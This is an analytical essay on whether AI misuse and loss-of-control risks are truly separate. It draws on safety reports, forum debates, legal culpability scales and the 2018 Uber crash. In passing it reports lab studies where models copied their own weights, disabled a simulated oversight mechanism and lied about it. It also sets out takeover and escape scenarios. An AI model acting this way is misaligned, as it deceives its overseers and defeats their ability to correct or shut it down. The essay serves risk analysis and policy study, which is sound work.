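# Whether the split between misuse risk and loss-of-control risk holds up

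## The two questions, and four things "the split holds" can mean

In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 article in The Independent, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that "the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it", while the long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Much writing on the dangers of advanced AI makes the same division between misuse, which is harm that people do with AI, and loss of control, which is harm from systems that nobody controls. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys published lists of such risks. Several include this pair under slightly different names, such as misuse and loss of control in one list and bad actors and rogue AI in another.

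Whether this split is sound matters to anyone who has to act on it. A legislator who thinks the two dangers are unrelated can write two laws and pass them in either order. A research funder who thinks so can put all the money into one and expect to lose nothing on the other.

The "who" half of the sentence rests on the assumption that an AI system does what its owner wants. The owner here is whoever decides how to build and use the system, whether a company, its investors or a state. The outcome is then as good or bad as the owner's aims and judgement. The "whether" half drops that assumption. If nobody can direct, correct or stop a system, it matters little who owns it.

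The article's own examples are less clear-cut than the sentence. For the near term, Hawking and colleagues pointed to armed forces considering weapons that can choose and eliminate targets. For the medium term, they pointed to an economy with great wealth and great dislocation. Neither is obviously a crime, since a defence ministry that buys such weapons and an employer who replaces staff with software may both be acting lawfully. The article turned only for the more distant future to machines that repeatedly improve their own design and end up out-manipulating human leaders.

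### Misuse, accident, misalignment, loss of control

Misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI system to do harm they intend, with the system doing what they ask. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. The system may function exactly as designed, and the danger comes from the person's intent (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025).

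An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways its makers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues describe an AI agent (a program that acts on its own over many steps) that runs a power grid. It has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut. They call this a mistake and expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on such mistakes as on human ones.

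Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and the goals its designers or users meant it to have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, gives a widely used example. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a place rather than collect the coin, and the two looked the same during training. Faulty feedback can also cause misalignment. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), describes a study in which people short of time rated a system's summaries. The summaries became more convincing but no more accurate, and often contained made-up quotations. Misalignment is thus a property of a system and need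 not hurt anyone, as the coin example shows.

Loss of control is the most serious of the four and the hardest to define. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. One example would be a system that copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to computers its developer cannot reach, and keeps running there after the developer switches off the original. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights, which is only one step of that scenario.

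In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed the evidence that the rest could follow. They graded 19 studies of properties that such a scenario would require, including deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This is a grade of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade does not cover newer ones.

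### Active and passive loss of control

Control can be lost in two different ways. In active loss of control, the system undermines its overseers, for instance by hiding what it does or making itself hard to shut down. Bengio and colleagues report small laboratory examples in which models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then, when asked, gave false accounts of what they had done.

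Passive loss of control can happen without any resistance from the AI. People hand over decisions and stop checking them because the decisions come too fast, are too complex to follow, or have so often been right. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a hypothetical organisation that first lets AI write its emails, then lets it take more important decisions because competitors already do, and after some years cannot switch it off without wrecking its own operations. Each step looks sensible at the time. The AI's goals need not be misaligned in this scenario, and people make all the decisive choices.

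A person may also cause active loss of control deliberately. Bengio, in the 2025 edition, considers a single motivated person who instructs a sufficiently capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also allows that loss of control could follow from a deliberate decision to release highly agentic systems. Most research leaves such deliberate cases aside. Uuk and colleagues, for example, consider only active loss of control that no human intended.

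### Where the labels and the questions part

"Misuse" corresponds only loosely to the "who" question, and "accident" or "loss of control" only loosely to the "whether" question.

The first case is harm done by an AI's owner. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user's harmful instruction that goes against the developer's intent, so a developer that turns its own system on its rivals or the public commits no misuse. Yet it is hard to think of a case in which more depends on who controls the AI. The ordinary sense of the word has nearly the same gap, since few people would call it misuse when a lawful owner uses a product for its intended purpose. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes that the common division into misuse and accidents neglects more diffuse harms of this sort. One of its examples is the drive towards autonomous weapons, the case with which Hawking and colleagues began.

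Accidents are mostly trivial. A scheduling assistant might unintentionally book a call in the wrong time zone, which its user can fix in a minute. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate such cases from serious ones by how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. In their terms, a deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as their example. The time-zone error is an accident and a deviation, and calling it loss of control would make the term meaningless.

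Misalignment and loss of control can also each occur without the other. Uuk and colleagues point out that sufficient safeguards might keep a misaligned system under control, though they add that researchers dispute whether such safeguards are possible for very capable systems. Stix and colleagues think a malfunction could cause a loss of control without any misalignment.

Control always belongs to somebody. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that most writing on the subject never defines control, and they propose to treat it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that account, one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. A chatbot that refuses a customer's request because its developer trained it to refuse is fully under the developer's control but less under the customer's. Stix and colleagues found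 that in defence documents "loss of control" can even mean that an adversary has gained control of a weapon, which belongs under the "who" question instead. The International AI Safety Report avoids this problem by defining loss of control as "outside of anyone's control". "Loss of control" has that meaning from here on.

### Four claims

Someone who says that the split holds may be defending any of four claims.

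**Exclusive categories.** On this reading, no harm belongs under both headings. One clear case that belongs under both refutes the claim as a strict rule, and many such cases would make the headings useless for sorting. The case of the person who orders a system to resist all interference is an obvious candidate, since a human intends the result and the system ends up outside anyone's control. Harms that fit neither heading show only that the list is incomplete, since two categories can exclude each other without covering everything. Not everyone who uses such categories claims they are exclusive. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.

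**Causal independence** means that the answer to one question does not change the answer to the other. Who owns a system must not affect the chance of losing control of it, and how controllable the system is must not affect who gets command of it or what they do with it. It would be evidence against the claim if two owners took different precautions with the same technology, or if one owner dropped precautions when a rival drew near. Bengio wrote in 2025 that competitive pressure "may partly determine" the risk of losing control, but did not measure the effect. The 2026 definition may also count against independence, because one of its conditions depends on the owner's decision to deploy the system. Bengio and colleagues write that a loss of control would require a capable system, a tendency to use its capabilities harmfully, and people who deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so.

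The split can mean a **sequence in time**, with ownership the problem now and controllability the problem later. This is the literal reading of the 2014 sentence. Serious early losses of control would count against this claim, as would fights over ownership that still matter once systems are very capable. Chin and colleagues hold that the potential for losing control has existed for a long time. If they are right, the sequence has already failed, but their conclusion depends on a far broader definition of control than most. A defender can also fall back on a weaker claim, that both problems exist throughout and only their relative importance shifts.

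"The split holds" can mean that the two risks have **separate remedies**, so a measure that helps against one does nothing for the other. This claim fails if one measure reduces both risks, and fails more badly if a measure against one makes the other worse. It may be the only one of the four meanings that matters to people deciding how to spend a budget, and they can accept it without taking a view on the other three.

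Some of these claims can hold when others fail. If some events are both misuse and loss of control, exclusivity fails, but the remedies might still separate, because one could treat each mixed event with one measure from each list. This is roughly what Shah and colleagues recommend for such mixtures. Even if ownership has no influence on controllability, the remedies could overlap, since monitoring a model's activity can catch a criminal user as well as a misbehaving model. Sequence can fail while exclusivity holds, because two distinct kinds of disaster may happen in the same year.

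### Causal dependence in numbers

Independence is the claim people most easily confuse with exclusivity. A small calculation with invented figures helps distinguish the two.

In a simple example, an AI system has a 16% chance of escaping control if its owner releases it untested. Each quarter of testing uncovers enough faults to halve that chance, so after *q* quarters it is 16% × (1/2)^*q*. A careful owner tests for three quarters if no rival is close behind and for two if there is one. A hasty owner tests for two quarters if there is no rival and does not test at all if there is one.

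| Chance of losing control (invented) | No rival close behind | Rival close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Careful owner | 2% | 4% |
| Hasty owner | 4% | 16% |

If the two questions were causally independent, all four figures would be the same. Here the highest is eight times the lowest, and because the system is identical throughout, only the owner and the pressure can account for the difference. (Real comparisons are messier, because a hasty company might also build more capable systems, and then the effects of haste and capability could not be separated.) The two causes also interact. Moving the system from the hasty owner to the careful one lowers the chance by 2 percentage points in quiet times and by 12 when a rival is near. An analyst who thought all four situations equally likely and entered the average in a risk register would write 6.5%, which is not the correct figure for any of them.

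Yet every disaster in this table is a loss of control rather than misuse, because neither owner means any harm. Exclusivity therefore holds even though independence fails. The sequence might hold too. If the system were released in 2045, after decades of argument over who should own it, the outcome of that argument would still decide which row of the table applies.

A defender of independence can reasonably dispute the halving. If the faults that matter are of a kind no test can reveal, the chance is 16% whoever owns the system. Ownership also makes no difference if the system is so docile that even the hasty owner runs no risk, or if a law obliges every owner to test for three quarters, which would make the chance 2% for all of them. Ownership matters only where precautions reduce the risk and owners are free to skip them.

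## Sorting cases: harms that fit both categories or neither

If the two categories exclude each other, some procedure should put every harm into exactly one of them. The simplest candidate is to ask whether the people who started the AI system wanted the outcome. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed this question in the discussion under *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post by the AI researcher David Krueger. ("X-risk" is existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent.)

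Byrnes considers a case in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human's, kills everyone, and asks whether the people who turned it on wanted that. He thinks the question is worth asking because newcomers tend to assume that somebody must have wanted it, even after he repeatedly tells them otherwise.

Asking whether the people who started the system wanted the harm puts every case in exactly one category, because the answer is either yes or no. A developer that turns its own system on the public wants the harm, so that case counts as misuse. But the answer can depend on whose wishes count. When a hacker uses a company's model to attack a power plant, the company switched the model on but did not want the attack. The case counts as misuse only if "the people who started the system" means the hacker who gave it the task.

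### The dictator who fails

Rob Bensinger, replying to Byrnes, widened the question from extinction to any sufficiently bad outcome and added a rule for mixed cases. Suppose someone builds an AI in order to become dictator but fails to align it, and it causes a disaster by pursuing its own goals. Bensinger counts this as an accident, even though the builder intended a different harm. His reasoning is that the builder's intent makes no difference if he is completely unable to achieve it, and that events will look much the same as in any other accident.

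That is reasonable for predicting what the system does once it has escaped, but less convincing for the period before. Someone who plans a coup has reasons to work in secret and avoid outside testers, so his aim may be part of why the system escaped. The dictator's aim would also matter to a court, though it might not matter to an engineer. Under the UK's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, as Ashton explains in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), a person can be guilty of attempting an impossible crime, such as murdering someone who is already dead.

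Bensinger's rule does not help classify a case in which someone orders a system to resist all interference, because that person gets what he wants. Under Byrnes's question, the case counts as misuse, although nobody can control the system. Unlike "wanted" and "unwanted," "misuse" and "loss of control" can both apply to the same case.

A mixed case can also start with the AI. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment by whether the user or the AI has the bad intent. They also describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, and in that case both have bad intent. Classifying the case only by whether the developers wanted the outcome, which they didn't, leaves out the human accomplice.

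### Bob's business AI

Villains and accomplices may be rare enough to set aside, and *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes a case with neither. Bob is considering buying an AI system that plans business strategy. It will make the difference between a thriving firm and a struggling one, which will change his life. He suspects that if businesses keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as firms run petrol vehicles even when their leaders expect climate change to be catastrophic in the distant future.

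Bob turns out to be right. The systems gather resources and influence over the centuries. Their only goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and they eventually put everything in the universe into many flourishing 21st-century companies, with nobody left to benefit.

Grace calls a bad outcome misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if only the AI wanted it, and an accident if nobody in power wanted it. Bob's case arguably fits all three. It looks like misalignment because the AI's values prevail. It also looks like misuse, because Bob knowingly chose the outcome and preferred it to an excellent human future in which his own business did worse. And it may be an accident, if the manufacturers or legislators who left the decision to Bob made a mistake.

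The outcome needs both Bob's choice and the system's values, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two was really responsible. If Bob and buyers like him decline to buy, misaligned strategy systems exist but never gain control of the resources. If they buy systems with no goals beyond their owners' goals, the systems still accumulate great wealth, but the owners can direct it. Even if they spent it foolishly, they would not be stuck forever with successful companies that serve nobody.

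This argument works for buyers as a group but not for Bob alone. If he refuses and his competitors do not, he will lose his business and almost nothing else will change.

Byrnes's question is also ambiguous in Bob's case, because Bob wanted the worthless future in one sense but not in another. He was not aiming at it and would presumably have been glad to have his profits without it, but when offered the two together, he took them. The case is an accident if "want" means "aim at", and misuse if it means "prefer, all things considered". Bensinger's rule cannot settle which it is, because Bob, unlike the dictator, achieved his aim.

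### Is a known side effect an accident?

Krueger told Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident". In his post, he argues that the word "accident" excuses the people who research, build and deploy a dangerous technology, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He thinks "misuse" is no better because it suggests that somebody set out to do evil and got what they intended, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of extinction in return for a large personal benefit.

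Several readers denied that "accident" excuses anyone. John Wentworth said the word makes him think of industrial accidents, in which an obvious danger was there all along and nobody dealt with it. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while still blaming Boeing. If anything, he thought, a word like "structural" lets people off more lightly, because it implies that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Byrnes cited the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which President Carter's commission had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Supporting Krueger, Olivier Coutu noted that people who work in road safety are abandoning the word because it sounds like an excuse.

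English evidently allows both usages, and no fact about AI depends on which one is chosen. Krueger acknowledged that Shah had a good point, and later explained that he objects mainly to using the two words as a dichotomy.

Byrnes tried to find out how much of the disagreement would remain without the word "accident". He asked whether Krueger would still object if a browser extension replaced the word everywhere with a phrase for an incident that the people who pressed "run" on the AGI's code did not specifically intend or desire. Krueger would still object, and this part of the dispute is about causes. He replied that even the new phrase assumes that there is such a thing as "the AGI code", which already excludes many of the ways things could go wrong.

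Byrnes then gave an example that supports Krueger's side. Two countries at war each have an AGI. The generals on both sides want their system to help them win, even if it kills enemy civilians and bystanders. Together, the two systems kill everyone on Earth. Neither system has misbehaved, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse. He agreed that "accident versus misuse" is a poor dichotomy for existential risk, but he kept a narrower distinction between an AGI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does things they never wanted.

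His original question was about the outcome, while this narrower one is about the system's behaviour. The two usually have the same answer, but they don't in the war, where nobody wanted extinction but each system was carrying out its orders. The war therefore counts as an accident if we ask about the outcome, but as a case of AI doing what people intend if we ask about behaviour.

Krueger doubted that even the narrower question has a firm answer. He wrote that it would be odd to say the designers in the war example intended what happened, and he suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications. A general who orders victory has not listed everything he would refuse to sacrifice for it. Byrnes accepted that some cases are unclear but regarded them as marginal. He worries most about an AGI that seeks power for itself and kills everyone, which is plainly unintended.

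### Five levels of culpability

Seb Farquhar, another participant, suggested that the events Krueger has in mind fall between the two words because they are negligent but not intended. The law has more detailed terms for this middle ground. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post about harms that arise from people's incentives, proposes a five-level scale. The levels are roughly as follows, with definitions that Ashton draws mostly from English and American law.

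- Intent: the person acts in order to bring the result about. It need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.
- Oblique intent: the result is a side effect that the person knows to be virtually certain. Someone who blows up an airliner for the insurance money is not aiming at the passengers' deaths, but he knows that they will die. In England this can be enough for murder.
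- Recklessness: the person knows of an unreasonable risk and goes ahead.
- Negligence: the person may be unaware of the risk but ought to have known.
- Accident: nobody could have expected the person to know.

Legal systems use different terms for levels of fault. The US Model Penal Code has purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, as Ashton notes in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021). The Code does not list accident because it falls below negligence, the lowest level of fault.

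Krueger's remark about known side effects covers both oblique intent and recklessness. Oblique intent involves a side effect that someone knows will happen, and recklessness involves one that they know might happen. The people he describes, who trade some risk of extinction for personal gain, are reckless in this sense. In the version of oblique intent that the Law Commission for England and Wales proposed in 1993, the side effect must be what would ordinarily follow if the plan succeeded, but the plan need not be likely to succeed. Under that wording, a company that thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of building a superhuman system, and believes that success would almost certainly end in disaster, would obliquely intend the disaster even though it thinks the disaster unlikely.

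The "Clarifications" post adds a real case to the hypothetical ones. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian. According to the post, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car drive overcautiously and look worse than competitors' vehicles.

| Case | Did those who started the system want the outcome? | Level on the legal scale |
|---|---|---|
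| Hacker attacks a power plant with an AI's help | Yes | Intent |
| Person orders a system to resist all interference | Yes | Intent |
| Would-be dictator loses control of his system | No, by Bensinger's rule | Intent for the attempted takeover, recklessness or less for the escape |
| Bob buys the business AI | No, if "want" means "aim at" | Oblique intent if he is sure of the result, recklessness if he only suspects it |
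| Two AGIs at war kill everyone | No | Anything from oblique intent to accident, depending on what the generals foresaw |
| Uber crash | No | Recklessness if the engineers saw the danger, negligence if they should have |
| AI overloads a power line that needs maintenance | No | Negligence if the operator should have supplied the information, otherwise accident |

Five of the seven cases get the answer "no". They include a man who knowingly gives away the future of humanity and a grid operator who may have done nothing wrong. Recording both cases only as "unintended" hides this difference between them.

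Using five categories instead of two also turns some disputes over labels into questions of fact. The "Clarifications" post said that the Uber crash could be described as an accident, since the engineers were partly incompetent. A commenter objected that the engineers had almost certainly realised the car would be less safe. On the five-category scale, this is a disagreement about what the engineers knew, which their emails might settle.

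Bensinger objected to terms like "recklessness risk" because they can draw attention to the developer's state of mind and away from the properties of the AI. A machine-learning researcher who hears the term may examine his own thoughts, find nothing that feels reckless, and conclude that the risk doesn't apply to him.

The table supports him in one respect. The hacker and the person who orders a system to resist interference are at the same level, although only the hacker can stop his system. The scale grades what people knew and wanted, not whether anyone can still correct or stop the machine. These are separate dimensions, so a case can be high on both, and "misuse" and "loss of control" can therefore overlap.

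The scale also applies to one person at a time, so Grace's story has no single level. Bob may be reckless, the manufacturer negligent and a legislator blameless.

### Sorting by who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, try to make room for harms with many authors. Their classification covers harm to society as a whole and takes the form of a decision tree. They start by asking whether some unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is of Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. If there is such a group, further questions follow about what it expected and intended:

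- A group that did not expect a major impact on society has caused a Type 2 harm, "bigger than expected".
- If it expected a major impact but no substantial risk, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected".
- If it anticipated the risk without meaning to hurt anyone, the harm is Type 4, wilful indifference.
- Intended harm is Type 5, criminal weaponisation, or Type 6, state weaponisation, depending on whether the creators act for a government.

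Every case ends at exactly one branch of the tree, so the six types don't overlap and together cover every case. Critch and Russell do not think this proves much, because classifying disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would be just as exhaustive but useless.

Type 4 is the category that Krueger found missing. It is illustrated by a fictional company, X-corp, that automatically tests variations of its product to attract more users. The testing system learns to make users cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an outside audit, but the auditors cannot understand the system and find no fault, so X-corp keeps growing and harming its users. Nobody at X-corp set out to harm them, but after the complaints the company can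 hardly claim ignorance. On the legal scale this would be recklessness, or oblique intent if the managers were sure of the harm. The tree does not separate the two. It also does not separate negligence from innocent accident, because Types 2 and 3 depend on what the creators expected, not on what they should have expected.

The tree handles harms caused by many actors together better than the legal scale does. Critch and Russell give the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010 as a real Type 1 harm. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. Their fictional example resembles Grace's. In it, firms adopt AI management tools because those that refuse cannot compete. Eventually, fully automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing trade mainly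 with each other and need no human input. Their objectives imitate those of past business leaders. By the time people realise that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, society depends on the companies too heavily to shut them down easily.

Byrnes's question is about someone's intention, and in this case there isn't one. Critch and Russell criticise an earlier classification for assuming that a system's creators share a single intention. They write that when several systems with different objectives are involved, there might be no well-defined "creator's intent". Krueger objects to the phrase "the AGI code" for much the same reason. If the crash counts as an accident just because nobody wanted it, then "accident" means only "not misuse".

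The classification also has awkward cases, because its questions are about creators and Bob is a customer. If many firms make business AIs, his story is Type 1. If one firm makes them all and foresaw the result, it is Type 4. What Bob knew does not affect the answer, although Grace's story depends on it. A criminal who abuses somebody else's product is hard to classify for the same reason. Critch and Russell put a delivery-drone program that someone alters to carry explosives under criminal weaponisation, even though the program's creators intended no harm. The tree also has no branch for loss of control, so a system that escapes could belong to any of several types, depending on what its makers expected.

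### Which cases sort cleanly

The two-way split works best when one identifiable group runs one system. For example, the hacker's attack on the power plant is purely misuse, and an AGI that escapes from developers who were trying to control it is purely a loss of control, even if the developers were careless.

A defender of the split can sort many of the disputed cases by stipulating that misuse requires someone to intend the harm. The eventual takeover in Bob's story then counts as loss of control, regardless of what Bob knew. This definition is coherent, but it groups people who could not have foreseen a disaster with people who saw it coming and took the money, so a risk register that uses it needs another column for what the owner knew.

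The stipulation does not resolve the case of the person who orders a system to resist everyone, which is both misuse and loss of control. That case shows that the two categories are not strictly exclusive. The stipulation also leaves the two-sided war unclassified, because nobody in it aims at extinction and both systems follow orders to the end. How much such cases reduce the value of the split depends on how common they are. The participants disagree about this, and none of them offers an estimate that would settle it. Grace calls Bob's case a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, and Krueger thinks that most existential risk from AI comes from incentives of this general kind, while Byrnes considers the unclear cases marginal.

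## Looking for causes behind the last step: the structural perspective

Krueger's belief that incentives lie behind most existential risk from AI has a more detailed forerunner in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argued that the usual division into misuse and accidents directs attention to the last step before a harm, where a person abused the technology or a system misbehaved. Policy then aims at that person or system, for example through punishment for offenders or ethical guidelines for engineers. They think the chain of causes is often much longer, so policymakers who look only at its end miss many chances to intervene.

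Their historical example is the railways of 1914. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them, but because timetables interlocked, a European country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. Many scholars believe this constraint helped turn largely defensive decisions into a world war, though historians still debate how much it mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure" for the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. To test whether structure matters, they ask if the risk would have fallen sharply had one agent acted differently, for example if the malicious user had no motive or the engineer was more careful. If so, it makes sense to concentrate on that agent. They argue that in many situations the risk would have stayed almost the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope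 became so steep than what set the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* adds that many hikers could set off the avalanche, so a policy aimed at individuals would have to stop every one of them.

### AI's effect on structure, and structure's effect on AI

AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped a state find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, the rival might fear losing them in a first strike. In a crisis, the rival would have a reason to escalate early, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The war that followed might not involve any AI system, but AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

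They see a similar danger in cyber conflict. States already have reasons to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, those reasons become stronger, and a crisis could escalate faster.

These examples fit neither heading, so they do little damage to the claim that the two categories exclude each other.

Influence in the other direction is more of a problem for the split, because the existing structure can make an AI system less safe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons can fail. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. If he was right, the chance of an accident with an American weapon depends partly on what other countries build. That would count against causal independence, because competition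 between owners would affect how safely each can control its own systems.

### The Uber crash, second by second

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structure affecting AI is the 2018 Uber crash, and their article is the source of the story that the brake was disabled for fear of competitors. They add that the car detected the victim early enough to brake, and that the engineers wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

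The article appeared nine months before the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report supports some of this account and contradicts an important detail. It also shows that the victim, Elaine Herzberg, was a pedestrian, not a passenger as the later forum post says.

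On the evening of 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software was approaching at about 44 mph. The car's records show how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
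| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path, so the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, and too late to steer around it |
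| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It therefore never detected that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay so that the software could check for a false alarm and the human operator could take over. If a crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

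The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. Her phone was streaming a television show, although her lawyers later said she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging app, according to Fox News. She looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

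The car had two emergency braking systems, which explains some of the confusion about "the" brake. Uber's software had the one-second delay, which the company attributed to concern about false alarms. Volvo's factory system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other because they used the same frequencies, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Neither company mentioned competitors as a reason. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

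The technical problem was real, but Uber was able to solve it. When it resumed testing nine months later, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority. The NTSB did not establish whether Uber would have done this earlier under less pressure.

There is other evidence of pressure. A few months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and it told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reported that a safety driver had emailed the head of the unit with worries about the change. According to a summary in Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*, Business Insider also found that managers had pressed engineers to make the ride smoother before a year-end demonstration.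 These reports support Zwetsloot and Dafoe's general claim that internal incentives reduced safety, but not their specific claim about the brake and Uber's competitors.

### Who would have had to act differently?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test gives a mixed result for the crash. If Vasquez had watched the road, Herzberg would probably have lived, but a different operator might not have made the testing programme much safer. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it rarely checked. The NTSB notes that people are very bad at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times.

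Uber could also reduce the risk a great deal by itself, without any competitor changing anything. After the crash it restored the second operator, installed cameras that warn operators who look away, and removed the braking delay. In the company's simulation, its newer software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

The result of the test therefore depends on whether the "agent" is the operator or the company. There was also a wider problem that Uber could not have solved alone. At the time of the NTSB's report, other developers could still test in Arizona just as Uber had. The federal regulator invited but did not require companies to submit safety assessments, and 16 had done so, while California alone had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator in the car.

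### A perspective or a third category?

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is first of all a way of examining any risk, including misuse and accidents, so adding "structural risk" to the list after those two misunderstands the idea. For example, a criminal who spreads disinformation with a language model is misusing it, but he may have the model only because its developers had professional reasons to publish it.

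If any risk can have structural causes, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In the first section's invented example, a hasty owner with a rival close behind had a 16% chance of losing control of its system. Either removing the rival or replacing the hasty owner with a careful one lowers the chance to 4%, so rivalry and haste each seem to account for three-quarters of the risk. These shares add up to 150% because most of the risk arises only when haste and rivalry occur together. It does make sense to ask how much a given change would reduce the risk, and here either change reduces it by 12 percentage points. *Clarifications* recommends asking questions of this kind.

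According to the post, people can still define a category of risks with mainly structural causes, provided that they say so and accept vague boundaries. One of its writers later had doubts even about the terminology, calling it a mostly confusing abstraction in the comments. The writer preferred to say that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of all three.

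Official and technical reports have treated structure both as a perspective and as a category of risk. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) separates risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that contribute to several risks. This is close to using structure as a perspective. Shah and colleagues instead make structural risks a fourth category, for harms in which no single agent is at fault. They say that such risks often need individual solutions, and they concentrate on misuse and misalignment.

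That may be a sensible way to limit a technical paper, but a separate category is easy to leave out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside inspections of leading AI companies. Its list of risks is not designed to cover structural ones, though the paper does not oppose auditing them. An auditor who followed the list could still ask whether deadlines had weakened a company's safeguards against misuse, but might not if they thought of incentives only as a structural risk.

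### Losing control without a villain or a malfunction

The structural perspective matters most to the split if people could lose control of the future even while every AI system did roughly what its owner wanted. *Clarifications* cites the first part of Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) as a story of this type, in which competent people who mean no harm gradually hand control to more advanced systems because they cannot otherwise keep up economically or militarily. The post also links the avalanche comparison to what Andrew Critch, the co-author of *TASRA*, described in 2021 as "agent-agnostic" processes, which would lead to much the same result whichever people or companies took part.

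*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, applies the idea to existential risk. It argues that people could steadily lose influence over the main systems of society, and that current trends and incentives might be enough for this to end in catastrophe, even without hostile AI or any single dramatic advance.

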